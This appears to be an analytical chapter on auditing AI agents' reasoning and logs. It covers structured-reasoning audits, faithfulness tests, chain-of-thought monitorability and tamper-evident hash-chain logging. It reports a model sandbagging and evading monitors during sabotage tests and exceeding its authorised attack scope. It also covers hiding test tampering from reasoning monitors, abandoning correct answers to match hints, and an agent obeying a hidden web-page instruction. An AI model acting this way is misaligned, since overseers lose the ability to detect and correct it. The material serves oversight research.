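Out of 1,000 traces, the skipped-rule audit would flag 140, of which about 111 would have the wrong answer. It would miss about 456 other wrong answers. About 79% of the flagged answers are therefore wrong, compared with 57% of all answers, but the audit finds only around a fifth of the errors. An operator could use it to decide which answers a person should look at first. It would be a mistake to treat the answers that pass as checked, since more than half of them are wrong.

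The arithmetic audit doesn't help find wrong answers. It flags about half of the traces, and those reach the right answer as often as the others. This is probably because of rounding. The benchmark accepts a number that is close enough to the target, while the audit requires exact equality before and after each simplification. The audit detects real discrepancies in the written calculation, but they rarely affect the result.

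Neither figure shows whether skipping a rule causes the wrong answer. A question with many rules gives the model more chances to skip one and to make other mistakes, so the audit may partly be picking out hard questions. Leng and colleagues report a correlation and don't separate the two explanations. The cause matters less if the aim is to enforce a procedure. A hospital that requires every rule to be considered would want to know about a skipped rule even when the score was right, as it was in about a fifth of the flagged traces.

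The audit also checks only whether the trace is consistent with itself. If the patient's case called for ten rules and `analyze_input` listed nine, the trace would pass with nine evaluations. An evaluation that used the wrong measurement from the patient's note could pass too. To catch these errors, someone has to compare the trace with the prompt and the note.

Leng and colleagues suggest that audits could provide signals for training later models. Those models might then skip fewer rules, but the training would also reward them for writing the right number of `evaluate_rule` lines whether or not they had considered each rule. That would make the audit less useful as a warning.

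A model can produce traces of this kind without being trained to. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was given two examples of the format in its prompt, and 15.8% of its traces on the rule-based task failed the same audit. Its accuracy was 0.18 when the trace failed and 0.43 when it passed. On arithmetic, failing the audit again made almost no difference to accuracy. These are small or older models, and a current one would probably skip fewer rules, so the audit would catch fewer errors.

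### Unusual sequences of steps

Someone has to write each of these audits for each task. Leng and colleagues also tried a method that learns from the traces, which they call a typicality audit. It discards everything in a trace except the order of the step names and asks how common that order is. In the simplest version, each step name $a$ has a probability $p(a)$ based on how often it appears, and a sequence of $n$ steps has the probability

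$$P(a_1, \ldots, a_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(a_i).$$

More elaborate versions use pairs or triples of neighbouring steps, or a hidden Markov model, which assumes that the sequence passes through a few unobserved stages. None of them requires data on which answers were right. The audit sorts the traces by probability, passes the most typical third, fails the least typical third and gives no verdict on the rest.

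On the rule-based task, the simplest version separated traces about as well as the hand-written audits did. Accuracy was 0.32 in the least typical third of traces and 0.57 in the most typical third. On formulas, the corresponding accuracies with a hidden Markov model were 0.72 and 0.97. Each extra step multiplies the probability by a number below one, so without a correction for length, a low score may mean only that the question was long.

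Typical reasoning can also be wrong. With the prompted Claude model on the rule-based task, the most typical third was less accurate than the least typical, at 0.33 against 0.47 in one version, although the difference was not statistically significant. Leng and colleagues also tried using typicality to decide which questions the model should attempt again. This used less computation than repeating every question equally often, but it did not significantly improve accuracy over a single attempt. They guess that many flagged questions were too hard for the model.

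### Formats for other purposes

Three other designs use a fixed format for purposes other than following a procedure. *AUDITPLAN* changes how a model is trained and has it commit to a safety decision before it answers. The other two leave the model unchanged. *Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026) turns a finished answer into steps that each need a justification, and *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) specifies a record that must exist before an agent's reasoning can have a lasting effect.

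| Design | Input | Output | What the checks cover | Effect on the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semi-structured reasoning, by Leng and colleagues | A question with rules or a formula | Named steps and an answer | Number, order and form of the steps | Changes its training, though prompting can also work |
| *AUDITPLAN* | A user's request | A hidden plan and a visible answer | Form of the plan, its correctness, and its match with the answer | Changes its training |
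| Theoria, by Saldivar and Slivinski | A problem and a model's answer | A justified proof, or a refusal to certify | Whether each justification covers every change | None |
| TRACE, by Chang and Chang | A claim or plan that an agent relies on | A typed record with a verdict | Form of the record, then its verdict | None |

### A commitment before the answer

The plan in *AUDITPLAN* is a few lines of JSON. It labels the request as benign, a jailbreak (an attempt to get harmful help) or leakage (an attempt to extract hidden instructions). It then states whether the model will answer, refuse or deflect, and lists any constraints on the answer. The harness can log the plan and remove it before the user sees the reply.

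The model first imitates 1,500 examples of plans and answers. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the reward for an answer depends on the plan that came before it. The central term is

$$g = \begin{cases} +2 & \text{correct plan, safe answer} \\ -0.5 & \text{wrong plan, safe answer} \\ -2 & \text{correct plan, unsafe answer} \\ 0 & \text{malformed plan, or wrong plan and unsafe answer.} \end{cases}$$

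If a student asks for a comparison of two training algorithms, the model might label the request a jailbreak and refuse. The refusal does no harm, but this rule deducts half a point for it, so refusing everything is no longer an easy way to appear safe. The full reward also includes separate terms for safety, leakage, helpfulness, the plan and its format.

The researchers tested a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 900 new requests, 300 from each of the three categories. "Weighted sum" in the table means the model wrote the same kind of plan but could earn the reward for its answer even if the plan was wrong.

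| Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Leakage attempts that succeeded | Benign requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.0% | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| Reward for the answer only | 20.5% | 0.9% | 15.6% |
| Free-form explanation, then answer | 18.9% | 0.9% | 9.8% |
| Structured plan, weighted sum | 24.0% | 1.0% | 11.0% |
| Structured plan, reward depends on plan | 11.6% | 0.4% | 2.0% |

The structured plan did not help much by itself. With the weighted sum, more jailbreaks succeeded than when the model gave a prose explanation or none. The improvement came when the reward depended on the plan. That result is an average over three training runs, while the alternatives had one run each.

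For an auditor, the quality of the plans matters more than the number of jailbreaks. In the best version of the 3-billion-parameter model, about 83% of plans had a valid format, so roughly one log entry in six would be unreadable. The threat label was right in 72% of plans, and the answer matched the plan's action in 80% of cases. Single runs on larger models did slightly better, with 86% valid plans at 7 billion parameters. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 97.5%, so valid formatting seems to depend on training details as well as size.

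Some of these checks also need information an operator won't have. The threat label counts as correct if it matches one the researchers attached to the request beforehand, and real requests arrive without one. A live program can still check the format and compare the plan with the answer. The comparison relies partly on phrases such as "I can't help with that", so it can show that a model explicitly planned to refuse and then didn't. It might miss an answer that opens with a refusal and then gives the harmful details. If the program finds that a model didn't refuse as planned, it can replace the answer with a standard refusal.

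The reward could also encourage misleading plans. When the model gives a harmful answer, the central term gives it 0 for labelling the request benign and −2 for labelling it correctly. Taken alone, this favours the record an auditor would least want, a harmful answer preceded by a plan that makes it look innocent. The other terms reward correct plans and penalise harmful answers, and they may outweigh this effect, but the researchers don't test for it.

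### A justification for every change

Saldivar and Slivinski's Theoria takes an answer that a model produced with access to web search and rewrites it as a series of states. Each state lists what is known so far and what remains to be found. Every step from one state to the next must be justified by a citation of a known result, a computation, or a fact given in the problem.

Let $S_{i-1}$ and $S_i$ be the states before and after a step, and $\Delta(S_{i-1}, S_i)$ the set of changes between them. Let $L_\tau(e_i; S_{i-1}, P)$ be the changes that the evidence $e_i$, of type $\tau$, permits in that state of problem $P$. A step is acceptable only if

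$$\Delta(S_{i-1}, S_i) \subseteq L_\tau(e_i; S_{i-1}, P).$$

For example, suppose the state contains $x^2 = 5x$, and the next state contains $x = 5$, with the computation "divide both sides by $x$" as the justification. The division works only if $x$ is not zero, and nothing in the earlier state rules out zero. A judge who asks whether the computation permits the whole change should reject the step. If the problem states that $x$ is positive, the proof has to introduce that fact in an earlier step. A reader could easily miss the assumption in ordinary prose.

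The judges are language models, one for each type of justification and another for the initial state. When a judge objects, a further stage checks whether the objection is pedantic, and another may add a standard convention as an explicit assumption. If the objection stands, Theoria tries a limited number of repairs and declines to certify the answer if they fail.

Saldivar and Slivinski ran Theoria on 185 expert-level questions from a cleaned version of Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult benchmark. Theoria certified 105 answers, of which 96 (91.4%) matched the answer key. It declined to certify the other 80, of which 58 were correct. The certified answers were more reliable than the full set, of which 83.8% were correct. But a much simpler method worked as well. The researchers had two strong models each give every answer a single confidence score, then kept the 105 answers each model scored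 highest. Of these, 92.4% were correct for one model and 93.3% for the other.

The format helped the model catch certain kinds of error. The researchers planted one error in each of 95 proofs and had the same model judge them either step by step, with the changes laid out, or as a whole. The model caught 90 errors when judging step by step and 79 when judging whole proofs. Most of the gap came from hidden assumptions (29 of 32 caught against 20), and the rest from invented citations (20 of 20 against 18). Results were identical for wrong arithmetic, circular reasoning and misapplied theorems. Saldivar and Slivinski had predicted this pattern from the format, because laying out the changes exposes a missing premise, but a wrong number is just as visible in prose.

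That is good evidence for the format, within limits. A program generated the errors, and nobody tried to write proofs that would fool these judges. The formal guarantee holds only if the states include every change and the judge is right, but in practice a language model finds the changes by reading. If the initial state records "at most" as "at least", the answer can be wrong even though every later step is soundly justified.

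Theoria writes its proof after the original model has answered, and may repair it along the way, so the certified proof can be better than the reasoning the model used. This is fine for deciding whether to rely on an answer, but much less useful for finding out why an agent sent a particular email.

### No lasting change without a record

Chang and Chang's rule is that an agent may not make a durable change of state, such as saving a fact to its memory or starting on a plan, until there is a TRACE record for the conclusion it is acting on. The record states the claim, what kind of claim it is, the premises and evidence for it, the objections, what evidence is missing, and a verdict.

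One example is the argument that students who have music lessons score higher in mathematics, so schools should fund music to raise scores. The record splits it into three claims. The first, that music students score higher, is an association, $P(\text{score} \mid \text{music})$, and the verdict is provisional acceptance if the data support it. The second, that lessons would raise scores, is a claim about an intervention, $P(\text{score} \mid do(\text{music}))$, where $do$ means that someone assigns the lessons instead of observing who takes them. Family income could explain the association, so the verdict is to defer, and the record lists the missing evidence, such as a randomised trial. The third, that schools should fund music to raise scores, is rejected because it rests on the unsupported causal claim.

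In the email case, one friendly message might lead the agent to try to store the claim that a partner firm is allowed to receive customer data. A TRACE record could mark that claim as deferred and list a signed agreement as the missing evidence. The program that controls the agent's memory would then not store the claim.

Such programs must treat a missing or unreadable record as a reason not to act, and must add their own decision to the record. They may decline to act even after a favourable verdict, since a program that controls payments may need stronger evidence than one that saves notes. Nobody can edit a stored record, and corrections go in as new revisions.

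The main weakness is that Chang and Chang let any process write the record, including a single call to a language model, and the storage service checks only that the record fits the schema. An agent that mistakenly treats an action as permitted could therefore produce a valid record with a favourable verdict. Chang and Chang acknowledge that using a model to examine a model's reasoning is circular, but reply that the typed fields at least make other checks possible. Someone must then measure how reliable those checks are, and they report no such measurements. Their main proposed test would compare two otherwise identical agents over several weeks, with only one required to have a record before it can write to its memory.

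### Whether to log reasoning at all

Bindschaedler and colleagues keep reasoning traces out of the Flight Recorder because the traces are unstable and private, and because a provider's contract may prohibit an operator from logging them. Chang and Chang, by contrast, object that a chain of thought normally disappears once the model has answered, and they want a record behind every lasting consequence of a model's reasoning.

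Part of the disagreement is about what a reasoning record is for. Two firms disputing an email sent by an agent need to establish what the agent proposed, who approved it and what was sent, and the reasoning may add little. A program that decides whether an agent should act on a claim needs the grounds for that claim before the agent acts. An engineer who wants to prevent the next bad email can use a reasoning record to find possible causes, even if the record proves nothing by itself.

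A fixed format addresses the complaint about stability fairly well, because the operator defines the fields and can keep them when it changes models. It does less for privacy, because a trace that works through a patient's note repeats parts of the note, and an agent that reasons about which customers to mention would put their names in another file. The plans in *AUDITPLAN* contain little more than a few labels, so they avoid most of this problem but explain much less.

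If a provider's contract prohibits logging a model's raw reasoning, an operator could ask the model to include a short structured account in its ordinary output. Leng and colleagues' results with prompts alone suggest that a capable model can supply one. Whether the ban would also cover that account depends on the contract's wording.

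## Whether the recorded reasoning is what produced the decision

Suppose the firm does log its agent's reasoning. In the entry for the disputed email, the agent reasons that the recipient works for a listed partner and that listed partners may receive sales summaries, so it may send this one. Both premises are true and the conclusion follows. But the agent had also read a web page with a hidden instruction to write to that address, and without the page it would not have sent the email. An auditor who relies on the entry will check the partner list and never look at the web page.

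### Well formed, valid and faithful

A trace is well formed if it follows its format and includes every required step or field. It is logically valid if each step follows from the evidence and the steps before it. It is faithful if the text reflects what produced the answer. A program can check the format, and a careful reader with the sources can check the logic, but neither can confirm faithfulness from the trace alone.

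A well-formed trace, with every field filled in, can still be invalid, for example if it adds two and one to get four. A valid trace can be unfaithful, like the entry for the email. A trace can also be faithful but invalid. *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) describes a case in which a user suggested to Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, that the answer to a sum was 50. The model added 20 and 25, got 45, and then gave 50 as the total to match the suggestion. The reasoning is invalid, but the trace looks like a faithful account of why the model answered 50.

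They also give an example of a tidy justification for an answer fixed beforehand. A buyer has $400,000, and a house costs $350,000 plus a 5% brokerage fee and a 12% transfer fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly worked out that the buyer would be $9,500 over budget. The user's hint was $11,403. A second model, playing a polite auditor, asked whether the hint pointed to a missed setup fee. Claude then assumed such a fee and answered $11,403.

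The problem mentions no setup fee, and the only reason to assume one of $1,903 is that it produces the hinted answer. A checker who accepted the fee as an assumption would find no error in the arithmetic. Because the auditor had suggested the excuse, the example is poor evidence of how often models do this unprompted.

Some papers use "faithful" in a different sense. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, call a step unfaithful if the information available to the agent doesn't support it well enough, and they measure the share of such steps in a trace. In their example, an agent correctly names the book series *Animorphs*, but only by assuming a link that it was supposed to establish. The agent's logic is faulty, but the trace may still accurately record how it guessed.

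### Planting a hint

Researchers can't look up the true cause of an answer, so one test of faithfulness creates a cause. The tester asks a question twice, once with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model answers B without the hint and C with it, the hint probably made the difference. The tester then checks whether the trace admits this. A simple measure is the admission rate,

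$$A = \frac{\text{answers that moved to the hint and whose trace admits it}}{\text{answers that moved to the hint}}.$$

Suppose adding a hint changes 80 out of 500 answers to the hinted one, and 32 of the traces for those 80 answers mention the hint's influence. The admission rate is 32/80, or 0.4. But models vary from run to run, so some answers would have changed anyway. If asking the questions again without the hint produces the hinted answer in 10 cases, perhaps only 70 of the changes were due to the hint, and the rate could be as high as 32/70, or about 0.46.

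The test covers only the influences that the tester thought to plant. A model's recorded reasoning might always mention a professor's hint but never the influence of a customer's name. The test also leaves out cases in which the hint made the model more confident in an answer it would have given anyway.

Someone must also decide whether a passing mention counts as an admission, and that judgment can change the result. Chang and Geng had a similar problem when they measured whether criticism improved models' answers. When GPT-4o judged Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses, criticism produced a net gain of 30 correct answers, but when the stronger GPT-5.2 judged the same responses, the result was a net loss of 11.

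Researchers were already running hint tests in 2023. Yuan and colleagues describe studies from that year that found written reasoning could rest on spurious cues, and that interfering with it had limited effect on the answer. Those studies predate the current reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

Chang and Geng report more recent numbers, although most of their models are now old too. They gave six models 500 arithmetic problems each, with and without a confidently stated wrong hint. The hint lowered accuracy by between 4.0 points (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 99.4% to 95.4%, a net loss of only 20 problems) and 8.8 points (GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 92.4% to 83.6%). These figures measure how much the hint influenced the answers, but they can't establish how faithfully the traces reported that influence, because they don't include how often the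 traces acknowledged it.

In the same experiment, an auditing model received each trace without the right answer and checked only whether the working supported the conclusion. For the sum, it flagged that the working gave 45 but the conclusion was 50, and Llama corrected its answer. With a stern auditor, Llama's accuracy rose from 90.2% back to 96.6%. Part of that gain may have come from the auditor's advice, because in the published example its feedback also included an instruction not to prioritise hints, and every hint was wrong. The method can expose a conflict between the working and the conclusion only if the trace contains that conflict.

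### Editing or cutting the trace

Another test of faithfulness interferes with the trace. The tester changes a number in it, deletes a step or cuts it short, and has the model continue from the altered text to an answer. If the model really uses its written reasoning, the answer should often change. Let $t_i$ be the original trace for problem $i$, $t_i'$ the altered one, and $a(\cdot)$ the answer that the model reaches from each. The dependence rate over $n$ problems is

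$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[a(t_i') \neq a(t_i)\right],$$

where the bracketed term counts as 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they match. If the answer changes in 150 of 200 problems, $D$ is 0.75. The tester should also rerun the unaltered traces, since a few answers will change by chance.

If planting a mistake in the reasoning trace rarely changes the model's answer, there are several possible explanations. The model may have determined its answer before writing the trace. It may have detected and corrected the mistake, which would mean that it did use the trace. Or the question may have been easy enough to answer without the trace.

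A high rate shows that the model relies on the text but not that the text is complete. In the email example, deleting the line about the listed partner might well stop the agent from sending anything, because it needed both the listing and the hidden instruction to act. The entry would do well on the test even though it omits the instruction.

One of Chang and Geng's experiments resembles this test. Five models answered questions about cause and effect, then revised their answers after the auditing model pointed out errors. Depending on the model, between 48% and 55% of the detected errors remained after the revision. Chang and Geng list ten cases in which GPT-4o acknowledged a mistake and still failed to reach the right answer. In one, it wrote that its previous derivation was flawed and then returned to its original answer. An admission of error in a log is therefore weak evidence that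 the model did anything differently afterwards.

An agent's written reasoning can also influence its later decisions. Yuan and colleagues point out that agents reuse their reasoning at later steps and write it to memory. A justification that played no part in an agent's decision to send one email could therefore lead it to send a second.

### Fifty-one cases that resisted every intervention

Each causal question described some evidence and a claim about what an intervention would do, and contained a trap. A typical trap was a confounder, a hidden factor that affects both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. In the strictest version of the audit, the auditor named the type of trap, and the model had to draw a diagram of the causes before answering again.

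All five models still failed in 51 cases. Chang and Geng describe the traces as structurally valid, with correct syntax, explicit variables and a coherent argument, but the same biased conclusions as before. In 17 cases the models failed to identify a confounder, and in 16 they used a correlation to support a claim about an intervention.

Their own breakdown doesn't quite fit that description. In eight of the cases the models gave a verdict with no reasoning, so at most 43 had a trace that could be valid. At least one other case had the right verdict but counted as a failure because the model didn't name the confounder. The auditor's advice was also unreliable for some traps. Its diagnoses of selection bias were right only a third of the time. For confounding, the largest group, its diagnosis was right 86% of the time, so bad advice probably explains few of those failures.

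The cases show that an audit comparing only the working with the conclusion will miss an error that both share. They are evidence about the models' logic, not about whether the record is faithful, since the models may have recorded their bad reasoning accurately. A reader who understands confounding could spot the flaw in the text, but nobody could spot the flaw in the email entry by reading it.

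### Monitorability and GPT-6 Astra

Faithfulness is hard to measure in general, and developers often measure monitorability instead. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines it as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. The monitor is usually another model. Monitorability is less demanding than faithfulness, because a trace can misstate most of the reasons for a decision and still contain a sentence that alerts the monitor.

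OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

OpenAI measured how well models can control their reasoning, using more than 13,000 tasks that came with instructions to modify it. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* gives the results for reasoning chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Astra followed the instructions in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. OpenAI considers a high score undesirable because a model that can shape its reasoning on request could also shape it for a monitor. However, a model may have this ability without being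 inclined to use it.

OpenAI also tested monitorability directly. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade the monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was concealing messages in ordinary-looking text. Monitorability also fell in the standard evaluations, which didn't push the model to evade monitors, according to passages from Astra's system card (OpenAI's detailed safety report) quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card's description of the decrease as "substantial" and present across most output lengths.

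OpenAI says the evidence that Astra could evade monitors comes largely from tests that instructed it to, and that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. But if the program that raised the flags read the model's reasoning, a model that revealed less would receive fewer flags for the same conduct, so the flag count is hard to interpret separately from the drop in monitorability. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond examining the chain of thought.

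The trend may extend beyond one model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening in the institute's pre-release tests. In December 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers have to meet criteria centred on monitorability before their models pass a first capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

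Changes in model design could make the problem worse. Astra uses a looped architecture, which passes data through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more computation without writing anything down. The experts Fortune (2026) interviewed feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

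### Rewarding reasoning for how it looks

Penalising reasoning that mentions cheating could make the reasoning less useful as evidence, though it is an obvious remedy when a developer finds models cheating and writing about it. Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 when its code passes a set of tests. An honest attempt passes 40% of the time, and tampering with the tests always works. The developer then deducts 1 whenever the reasoning mentions tampering.

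| Behaviour | Average reward before the penalty | Average reward after the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Tamper and write about it | 1 | 0 |
| Tamper and leave it out | 1 | 1 |

Before the penalty, the model gains nothing by leaving the tampering out of its recorded reasoning, but afterwards it earns the most by tampering without mentioning it. The developer would see fewer mentions of tampering and could easily conclude that the model was cheating less.

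OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, includes a guideline for reinforcement learning that automated graders, the programs that score a model's attempts during training, should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. According to the Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, this is meant to prevent models from learning to evade monitoring of that reasoning. The guideline removes direct pressure on the reasoning, but indirect pressure may remain. The same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, so training that changes one could also change the other.

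Developers have accidentally broken the rule against grading a model's reasoning during training. Graders saw the reasoning during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence that this had not damaged monitorability. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error at Anthropic that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. Such exposure weakens the case for taking the models' reasoning at face value, though it doesn't by itself show that the training taught them to hide anything.

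The same concern applies to the structured records of Leng and colleagues and *AUDITPLAN*, since their training rewards the record itself.

An auditor with only the log of a single run can't tell whether the developer ever graded the model's reasoning. That information is in the training records, which the firm that deployed the email agent doesn't have. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need persistent, deep access to developers to verify, among other things, that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that someone would detect any subversive reasoning.

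### When the provider keeps the reasoning

The firm may not have the original reasoning, because some providers withhold it or return only a summary. One reason is to prevent distillation, which means training one model on another's output. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* treats protecting exact reasoning traces as important for cyber safety, and treats resistance to extracting them as something to measure.

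An auditor who sees only a summary may miss the real reason for a decision, either because the original trace omits it or because the summary leaves it out. Suppose the traces mention a hidden influence half the time and the summaries keep four out of five of those mentions. The auditor would then see the influence in only 40% of cases. If a summary didn't mention it, the auditor couldn't tell whether the model or the summariser had left it out.

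A tester can still plant hints and check the summaries for admissions that the model used them, but this would measure the model and the summariser together. Editing the trace requires access to the original text and a way to make the model continue from the edited version. Without that access, the auditor has to rely on the action record and can use the summary only for leads, even if it is signed, because a signature doesn't make the stated reason true.

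The provider may hold much more of the reasoning. OpenAI monitors full runs, including chains of thought, when it uses Astra internally, and it has added monitoring for misbehaviour to all external use of Astra that involves tools. In a dispute over whether the model or the harness was at fault, the provider could be both an interested party and the only one with the original reasoning. An auditor would need a right to see that reasoning, ideally agreed before the dispute.

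### The case for reading it anyway

Unreliable reasoning can still help people find faults. In 2025, OpenAI tested this on agents that had to make unfinished code pass a set of tests. A monitor that read the agents' reasoning, actions and final outputs was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert the tests. During training, the team also noticed two ways of cheating that had spread to nearly all the environments.

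Reading an agent's reasoning also seems to add something to watching its actions. An OpenAI paper with 13 evaluations found that monitors did substantially better with the chain of thought than with actions alone, according to a summary by the company Winsome Marketing. The paper, which predates Astra, judged frontier reasoning models to be fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Another 2025 paper, co-written by several OpenAI researchers, had already called such monitoring valuable but "fragile", Gizmodo reports.

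Astra's reasoning has remained useful in at least one investigation. The AI Security Institute tested in simulated environments whether the model would attack targets outside its authorised scope. Astra completed an attack through the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs. Financial Express reports that the model often recognised the scope in its reasoning and went beyond it anyway. Its actions alone would not have shown whether it had misunderstood the scope. When the researchers made the limits more explicit, the behaviour became much less common.

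An incriminating trace is much stronger evidence that an agent broke the rules than a clean trace is that it followed them. Suppose an auditor starts with a 50% estimate that an agent broke the rules, and 0.5% of compliant runs produce incriminating traces. The table shows how each kind of trace should change that estimate if 60% or 20% of rule-breaking runs produce incriminating traces.

| Guilty runs that reveal it | Chance of guilt after an incriminating trace | Chance of guilt after a clean trace |
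| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 99% | 29% |
| 20% | 98% | 45% |

Suppose, for illustration, that monitorability falls from 60% to 20%. An incriminating trace remains almost as strong as evidence of wrongdoing, although the auditor will find one less often, while a clean trace becomes nearly worthless as evidence of innocence. This assumes that innocent agents rarely write anything suspicious. If agents often consider a forbidden action and then reject it, an incriminating trace is weaker evidence too, and the auditor needs the action record to find out what they did.

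*Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. The email agent is such a case, because a message to a listed partner looks like ordinary business and the three-line justification looks fine. The context provenance field in the action record is a better lead, because it lists the web page among the things the agent had read. An investigator could rerun the agent without that page to see whether it still sends the email.

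## Sealing the record with hashes, signatures and outside checkpoints

The context provenance field leads an investigator to the web page only if nobody has edited the entry since the harness wrote it. Once the recipient complains, the firm has a motive to remove the page's hash, or to alter the approval so it appears to cover the customer file. Hashes, signatures and outside checkpoints can expose such an edit, but they can't prevent it or help with events the harness never recorded.

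### From one entry to a checkpoint

A hash depends on every byte, so the recorder needs a fixed way of writing each entry. JSON allows the same entry to be written in several ways. For example, `{"to": "ortiz", "files": 1}` and `{"files": 1, "to": "ortiz"}` mean the same thing but have different hashes, and numbers and accented letters can also be written in more than one way. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore use a deterministic form of CBOR, a compact binary format, which fixes the order of the fields and the encoding of numbers. JSON can also work if everyone follows the same formatting rule. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026), a design for a gateway that approves or refuses tool calls, sorts the fields and removes the spaces before hashing.

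The Flight Recorder splits each event into a payload and an event record. The payload holds the full content, such as the text of an email. The short event record holds the payload's hash, a sequence number, the time, the tool's name and the previous record's hash. The later steps use only the event records, so an auditor can check the log without reading anyone's email.

The link to the previous record turns the log into a hash chain. If $H$ is the hash function and $e_i$ is the record at position $i$, each record stores

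$$e_i.\mathrm{prev} = H(e_{i-1}).$$

If someone changes record 37, its hash no longer matches the one stored in record 38. To hide the change, they have to update record 38, which changes the hash that record 39 should hold, and so on to the end. They can do this quickly, since the Flight Recorder takes about 48 microseconds per event and rebuilding a chain of 10,000 records would therefore take about half a second. The chain is useful mainly because anyone outside who kept a copy of the latest hash can detect a change to any earlier record.

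Checking one record against that latest hash means going through every record after it. A Merkle tree shortens this check. The recorder groups records into batches of 100, called epochs. It hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains, the Merkle root $M_t$ of epoch $t$. A hundred records need seven rounds of pairing, because six rounds cover only $2^6 = 64$ records and seven cover $2^7 = 128$. The recorder fills the empty places with copies of the last record's hash.

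Suppose the disputed email is record 37 of its epoch. The firm gives the auditor the record and an inclusion proof, which is a list of seven hashes. At each step the auditor hashes the result so far together with the next hash on the list.

| Step | The supplied hash covers | The result covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Record 38 | Records 37–38 |
| 2 | Records 39–40 | Records 37–40 |
| 3 | Records 33–36 | Records 33–40 |
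| 4 | Records 41–48 | Records 33–48 |
| 5 | Records 49–64 | Records 33–64 |
| 6 | Records 1–32 | Records 1–64 |
| 7 | Records 65–100 | Records 1–100 |

The last result should equal $M_t$. Each hash is 32 bytes, so the proof takes 224 bytes, and the auditor learns nothing about the content of the other 99 records.

The recorder then links the epochs to one another. The epoch root is

$$R_t = H(M_t \,\|\, R_{t-1}),$$

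where $\|$ means that one value follows the other, and 32 zero bytes stand in for the missing root before the first epoch. If the firm deletes a whole epoch, the next root no longer fits the one before it.

Finally, the operator signs $R_t$ and deposits it with an outside party as a checkpoint. An auditor who has worked through the seven steps needs one more hash, the previous epoch's root, to compute $R_t$ and compare it with the deposited value. If the two values match, the record is the one the log held at the time of the deposit. The outside party stores 32 bytes and never sees the email.

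### Older designs for untrusted machines

Bindschaedler and colleagues describe their cryptography as standard, and much of it goes back to Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*. They considered a machine that keeps a log and that an attacker might one day take over, such as an electronic wallet that contacts its bank only occasionally. An earlier conference version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, sets out the steps. The machine shares a secret key $A_0$ with a trusted machine elsewhere. It uses the current key $A_j$ to compute an authentication code for entry $j$ and everything before it, then replaces the key with

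$$A_{j+1} = H(\text{“Increment Hash”}, A_j)$$

and erases the old one. An intruder who arrives just after entry 500 finds $A_{501}$ and can't run the hash backwards to recover the earlier keys. The intruder can delete old entries but can't write convincing replacements, and the trusted machine will notice at the next contact. From entry 501 onwards the intruder can write anything.

Schneier and Kelsey point out that a machine with a fast, reliable connection needs none of this, because it can send each entry to the trusted machine immediately. Most agents have such a connection, so copying the log elsewhere as it grows is a serious alternative. The copy has to go somewhere the distrusted party doesn't control. Erasing keys has a similar limit, since a dishonest operator can keep a copy of $A_0$.

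Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assumed that the party keeping the log is untrustworthy from the start. Their logger signs a new root after every event, and auditors can demand proofs at any time. In a log of 80 million events, their tree-based prototype needed about 3 kilobytes of data to prove that a given event was present, where a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. Crosby and Wallach also stress that somebody has to ask for the proofs, because a logger that knows nobody will check a root is free to alter the events behind it.

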